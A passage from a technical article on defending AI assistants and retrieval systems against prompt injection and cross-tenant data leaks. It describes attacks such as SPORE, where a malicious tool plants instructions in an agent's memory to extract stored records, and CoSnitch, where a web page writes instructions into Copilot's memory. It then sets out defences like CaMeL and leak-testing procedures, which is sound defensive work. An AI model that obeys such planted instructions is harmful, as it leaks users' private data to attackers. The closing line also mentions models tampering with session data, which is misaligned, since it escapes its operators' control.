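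The application also has to clean each piece of output before displaying it. SearchLeak succeeded because the browser loaded an image before Copilot had finished cleaning the answer. Reprompt succeeded because a safeguard did not cover later requests, so the check has to apply to every outgoing request, including repeats and requests that follow from an earlier response.

A company that builds its own assistant can avoid many of these problems by not loading web addresses the model writes. The application can show answers as text without images. If users need links to the source documents, ordinary code can create them from the document numbers the database returned. A tool that reads web pages can be restricted to addresses the user typed. This would prevent the assistant from following links it finds during research, so a company might offer that ability in a separate assistant with no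 access to internal documents.

These restrictions do not stop a direct attacker, and they cover only web addresses. A company also has to examine every tool whose output an outsider can see, such as one that sends email or adds a comment to a support ticket.

### Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive documents

Willison attributes EchoLeak, like the earlier leaks he had listed, to a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A company can separate the private data from the untrusted content instead of blocking the way out. In the running example, outsiders write the 700 support tickets, so the company could put the tickets in their own namespace. One type of session would search the tickets and the company-wide chunks, and another would search everything except the tickets.

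A planted ticket could then reach 1,700 chunks instead of 5,900, and none of the sales department's 4,200 internal chunks. The employee could no longer ask about a complaint and the contract it refers to in the same session. The separation also works only if no one has copied an outsider's text into an internal document, which is hard to guarantee when employees paste customers' emails into their notes.

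Information-flow control offers a less rigid separation. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks the labels before every action. Debenedetti and colleagues applied this to AI agents in a system called CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the sales employee asks about the notice period in a customer's contract. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

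1. A planning model reads her request but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that searches for the contract, extracts the notice period and displays it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program has to extract something from retrieved text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and its permitted readers. Anything calculated from the value inherits the labels.
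5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. It would refuse, for example, to send text from a contract to an outside address.

If the search also returns the planted ticket, the second model may follow the ticket's instruction and give a wrong notice period. But it cannot start a search for salary bands, because it has no search tool and the program was complete before any model read the ticket. In this example the program contains one search, so the session retrieves 5 chunks whatever the ticket says.

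Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work with email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The guarantees depend on correct policies and a correct interpreter, but not on the model recognising an attack. The design is poorly suited to tasks whose next step depends on instructions in the retrieved text, such as "do what this customer's email asks".

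CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does little to prevent direct injection. If the attacker is the user, the planning model will write a program with as many searches as they ask for. The permission filter and the cap on chunks still apply to those searches.

### Instructions that stay in a user's memory

Many assistants keep information from earlier sessions in a long-term memory, which the system searches much like a document store. Products usually give each user a separate partition, which prevents one user from querying another's memories. Gao and colleagues show that a malicious tool can still extract memories from inside a user's own partition.

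The attacker develops a tool that other people's agents use, such as a weather service. The agent retrieves memories related to whatever it has just read, including the tool's replies, and often includes some of those memories in its next call to the tool. The attacker can therefore use the tool both to deliver the hostile instruction and to receive the leaked memories. The attack works without the agent ever retrieving another user's memories.

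Normally, the tool can act only when a user's request calls for it, and the framework stops the agent after a certain number of calls. Repeating an instruction in every reply also makes the searches similar, so they keep returning the same memories. The attack, called SPORE, gets around these limits by leaving instructions in the agent's own records. One stays in the current conversation so that later replies can focus on new topics. Another can remain in long-term memory and restart the extraction in a later session without the user calling the tool again.

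In simulations with agents based on GPT-5 mini, SPORE extracted 80.0% of the stored records when the attacker could trigger the tool without limit, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. The lower figure is more relevant for most tools, since users rarely call a tool such as a weather service hundreds of times. Newer models may respond differently. In systems with many users, Gao and colleagues also linked the extracted records to individual people through OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting an application access to an account.

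CoSnitch involved a similar weakness in a commercial product. Varonis found that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant an instruction in Copilot's memory. Changing passwords, ending all sessions and enrolling the device again are standard steps after an attack, but they don't clear the memory, so the user had to delete the instruction by hand in the settings.

Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* advises organisations to review Copilot's memory entries regularly and to limit the permissions of connected applications. Reviews would be easier if the assistant recorded the source of each entry, because an administrator could then delete everything that came from a particular web page or tool.

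A company that builds its own assistant can also stop the model from saving a memory after it has read untrusted text in the session, unless the user approves the entry outside the chat. The assistant would then fail to remember many useful things, because much of what employees discuss with it comes from emails and web pages. Restricting what the assistant sends to outside tools is less disruptive. For example, if a request to a weather service can contain only a date and a city from a fixed list, it can carry little private data, such as a user's medical history.

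## Testing whether the limits hold

A company can test these limits without knowing whether its model would follow an injected instruction. The tester takes the model's place, calls the search tools with any arguments an attacker might choose, and records what they return. This follows NIST's advice to assume that the model's output is malicious.

### Marked documents in every partition

The basic test uses documents that contain unique random codes, so that the tester can recognise their chunks anywhere. For the running example:

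1. The tester writes eleven harmless documents on invented subjects, each with its own code, and saves one in each department's folder and one in the company-wide folder. The normal ingestion job loads them, which also tests whether it labels them correctly.
2. The tester creates one test user in each department and logs in as each of them in the usual way.
3. As each user, the tester searches for the text of all eleven documents, using every tool that returns chunks.
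4. If a tool accepts a namespace, user ID or document number, the tester tries other departments' values and empty ones.
5. The tester records every code that comes back and whether the user was allowed to read it.

Each user may read two of the eleven documents, so step 3 takes 110 searches per tool, 20 permitted and 90 forbidden. The permitted searches are a control, because if the sales user cannot find the sales document, the other users' failure to find it does not show that the limits work.

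tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) recommends a similar test and claims that almost no teams check whether one tenant can retrieve another's data. That is a blogger's impression, not a survey. Redfox Security's *Testing Multi-Tenant AI Applications for Data Leakage* adds two places to look, caches that match similar questions and models fine-tuned on every customer's data. To test a cache, the tester asks a question as a permitted user and repeats it as a forbidden one. A fine-tuned model could reproduce a marked document without any search, so the tester has to question it with retrieval switched off.

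A quicker check uses the same text in all eleven places, with a different code in each. A sales user who searches for that text should see at most two codes. Each search returns five chunks, and the eleven copies should outrank everything else, so if the filter lets through even one copy from another department, a forbidden code will appear in the results.

### Chunks that never appear in the answer

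A tester who reads only the model's answers will miss chunks that the system retrieved but the model did not repeat. Under the Pirates attack, for example, DeepSeek-V3 reproduced no retrieved chunk for 88% of queries, even though those queries put chunks into the prompt. A different injected instruction or a new model might have revealed them.

An attacker can learn more than the retrieved chunks show. Arzanipour and colleagues define a guessing game in which a coin toss decides whether a document is in the store. The attacker sends a query, sees the answer and guesses whether the document is there. If the guesses are right noticeably more than half the time, the system reveals the document's presence, even if it never returns the text.

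A tester can adapt this game by running the same search for forbidden content before and after planting a marked document. The results should be identical. If the database picks the five nearest chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, the marked document takes one of the five places and the user may receive only four results. An attacker could use the missing result to learn whether the personnel department has a file about a particular employee.

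### Two leakage rates

Arceo and Narsing report leaks in two ways. The cross-tenant leakage rate covers only probes, which are searches for something the user may not read. The authorisation violation rate covers all calls, including ordinary ones:

$$\text{cross-tenant leakage} = \frac{\text{probes returning at least one forbidden chunk}}{\text{all cross-tenant probes}}$$

$$\text{authorisation violation} = \frac{\text{calls returning forbidden data}}{\text{all calls}}$$

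Suppose a mistake opens the personnel namespace to everyone, and nine of the 90 forbidden searches return its marked document. The cross-tenant leakage rate is 10%. If the 20 permitted searches return nothing forbidden, the authorisation violation rate is 9 out of 110, or 8.2%. Adding 1,000 ordinary searches that don't leak would reduce the violation rate to 0.8%, even though the namespace would still be open to everyone.

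The authorisation violation rate is useful because it includes leaks from innocent questions, but it means little unless the reader knows the mix of calls that produced it. Neither rate shows how much leaked, since a probe that returns five forbidden chunks counts the same as a probe that returns one. The tester should also record how many forbidden chunks each probe returns.

### How many probes are enough

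If a share p of probes leaks and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest leak rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Probes without a leak | Highest compatible leak rate | Chance of at least one leak if the true rate is 0.2% |
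|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 16% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 95% |

The first two rows match the numbers of injection and cross-tenant probes in the Red Hat study. The last column uses the leak rate from Budigi and Sirigiri's simulation. A test with 90 probes would probably miss a fault that rare.

At a leak rate of 3.3% per search, a hijacked session with 200 searches would almost certainly obtain a forbidden chunk, and at 1% the chance would be about 87%. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one such session in 20 would leak, the tester needs about 11,700 probes without a leak. Running that many is practical without the model, since Arceo and Narsing measured about 0.3 seconds for a filtered search, which puts the total at roughly an hour.

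### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that an attacker picks probes at random, as the tester did, and doesn't learn from the results. A real attacker changes the next query after seeing the last answer. If one of an application's 40 search functions lacks its filter, a tester who picks functions at random will see a leak in about 2.5% of forbidden probes, but an attacker who has found that function will see a leak in every one.

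The formula also overstates the evidence gained by repeating similar probes. A permission filter doesn't use the wording of an injected instruction, so sending 90 wordings through the same function tests much the same code 90 times. It is better to test every combination of function, type of user and argument at least once. Random repetition is suited to intermittent faults, such as a reused database connection that keeps the previous user's identity. The tester can look for these by running searches for many users at the same time.

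After that, someone should try to break the system by following up on every odd error or missing result. If a skilled tester fails, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't provide a leak rate.

Published standards can help a company find gaps in its list. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, contains 191 testable requirements in version 1.0. Its twelve chapters include ones on access control, vector databases, MCP and logging, and a wiki gives audit steps for each requirement. OWASP recommends meeting at least the second of the standard's three levels for most production systems. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for direct injection, indirect injection and leaks of sensitive data. An older standard from WDTA (2024), an international digital technology body, also covers testing embeddings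 and vector databases.

### Withdrawing a key

To test encryption, the tester first asks a question that retrieves the marked sales document, so that copies of it reach the caches and logs. The tester then withdraws the sales key and checks every place where the text could remain readable:

| Place | Check | Possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Open it as a sales user | The server still has the data key in memory |
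| Chunk text in the index | Search for the document and look for its code in the database files | The ingestion job stored the text under another key |
| Embedding in the index | Compare the stored embeddings with the document's own | The database kept the embedding unencrypted |
| Cache | Repeat the question, then reword it | The application returns a saved answer |
| Logs and chat histories | Look for the code | The application stores prompts as plain text |
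| Backups | Restore one on an isolated machine without the key | The backup includes the key or an older plain copy |

A document removed from the index can still influence cached prompts and summaries, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). Looking for the code isn't always enough, because a summary may drop the code but keep the facts. The marked document should therefore also mention something invented, such as a supplier that doesn't exist. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends deleting or encrypting stored prompts and results once the system no longer needs them.

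Embeddings need their own check because a database may hide a deleted record without erasing it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500. Ordinary requests for the deleted records returned nothing, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. In a separate test with 98 biographies, running Vec2Text on deleted embeddings recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places.

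Some of those details could have been lucky guesses or could have matched records that were still live. So Chakraborttii and colleagues examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered correct details from nine of them. The attack performed very poorly on real hospital notes until they trained it on medical text.

Chakraborttii and colleagues' remedy is to encrypt a user's embeddings and destroy the key, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. The signature on the resulting record shows that the company recorded a key change, but not that every copy of the key is gone. They warn that an ordinary deletion in SQLite, the database they used for key records, can leave a key readable on disk. The published procedure also seems to encrypt the embeddings only at deletion, in which case earlier backups would still contain unencrypted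 ones. The tester should therefore look for both the old key and the old embeddings.

### Revoking access

To measure how long a permission change takes to apply, the tester moves a test user from personnel to sales, then searches as that user once a minute until the marked personnel document stops appearing. This gives the delay to within a minute. The tester should make the change in the company's staff directory, because changing the vector database directly would skip the jobs that copy permissions. The tester should run one set of searches with a login token issued before the change and another with a new token.

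Delays in removing access can add up to much more than a day, even if no single setting is longer than that. Suppose a job copies permissions every 24 hours, tokens last 8 hours, and a cache without permission checks keeps answers for 24 hours. If a user loses access just after the job runs, the old permission stays in effect until the next run, 24 hours later. A token issued just before that run works for another 8 hours, and an answer cached just before the token expires remains available for another 24. The personnel text could therefore stay readable for 56 hours.

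The tester should score searches made before access is revoked separately from those made after, because a combined score can hide a complete failure. If 95 of 100 searches come before the revocation, a system that ignores it still gives the right result 95% of the time. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) reports the two separately for web applications. Its detection method wrongly blocked none of the legitimate requests before a revocation and blocked all the requests after it.

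A store may still return a record after it has been marked as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems an outdated company policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. None of the systems enforced the revocation in every case. Some never recorded the revocation, some recorded it without showing it to the application, and some showed it but returned the old policy anyway. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the outdated one higher in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

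These failure rates are for revoked facts rather than revoked access rights, so they do not apply to permission filters. But a permission test can go wrong in the same way if the tester checks only that the database recorded the change.

Restoring a backup can also undo a revocation. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which deals with removing poisoned documents, separately measures how long searches keep returning an item and how long the database takes to physically erase it. Old snapshots may still contain the item even after the database erases it. The system therefore has to keep a list of revoked items and apply it whenever someone restores or rebuilds the store. The tester checks this by restoring a snapshot from before the revocation and repeating the search.

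### Signs in the logs and reasons to retest

Logs can reveal failures between tests if they record the user, the namespaces searched, the chunk numbers returned and the time. Storing chunk numbers instead of text avoids creating another readable copy. ISC2's *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026) describes an agency whose AI application did not tell the database which employee had made a request. Without the employee's identity, even complete database logs cannot show whether a result was permitted.

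| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| The database does not know the user | Every query has the same login and no user ID |
| A filter is missing | A query has no tenant, or a returned chunk's label is outside the user's rights |
| The model can choose the namespace | The namespace searched does not match the login token |
| A connection keeps an old identity | The application and the database record different users for one request |
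| A cache ignores permissions | A user receives a saved answer based on chunks they may not read |
| A withdrawn key still works | The database returns text encrypted with that key after its withdrawal |
| Permissions are out of date | A user receives chunks after losing access to them |
| A restored backup ignores revocations | A revoked chunk number appears in new results |

The company can leave the marked documents in the live store as alarms. OWASP's *Input threats* lists access to such planted items without a legitimate task as one of the signs that several agents are working together. If a marked document reaches a user from another department, a boundary has failed. Nobody has a reason to ask about an invented subject, so even if the document reaches someone in the right department, that person's session may be copying everything it can find.

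Any change to how the system finds or authorises chunks should trigger a retest. Such changes include a new tool or argument, a different cache, a new source of documents, a reorganisation of departments, a change to the login system, a restored backup and a database update. Database updates matter because correct row-level rules can still fail in some versions. tianpan.co cites CVE-2024-10976, a PostgreSQL flaw that let queries get past such rules.

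Changing the model doesn't affect the direct searches, which don't use it. The change matters if the agent has a command line or can edit files, because some models tamper with session data and others don't, as the hotel trials showed.
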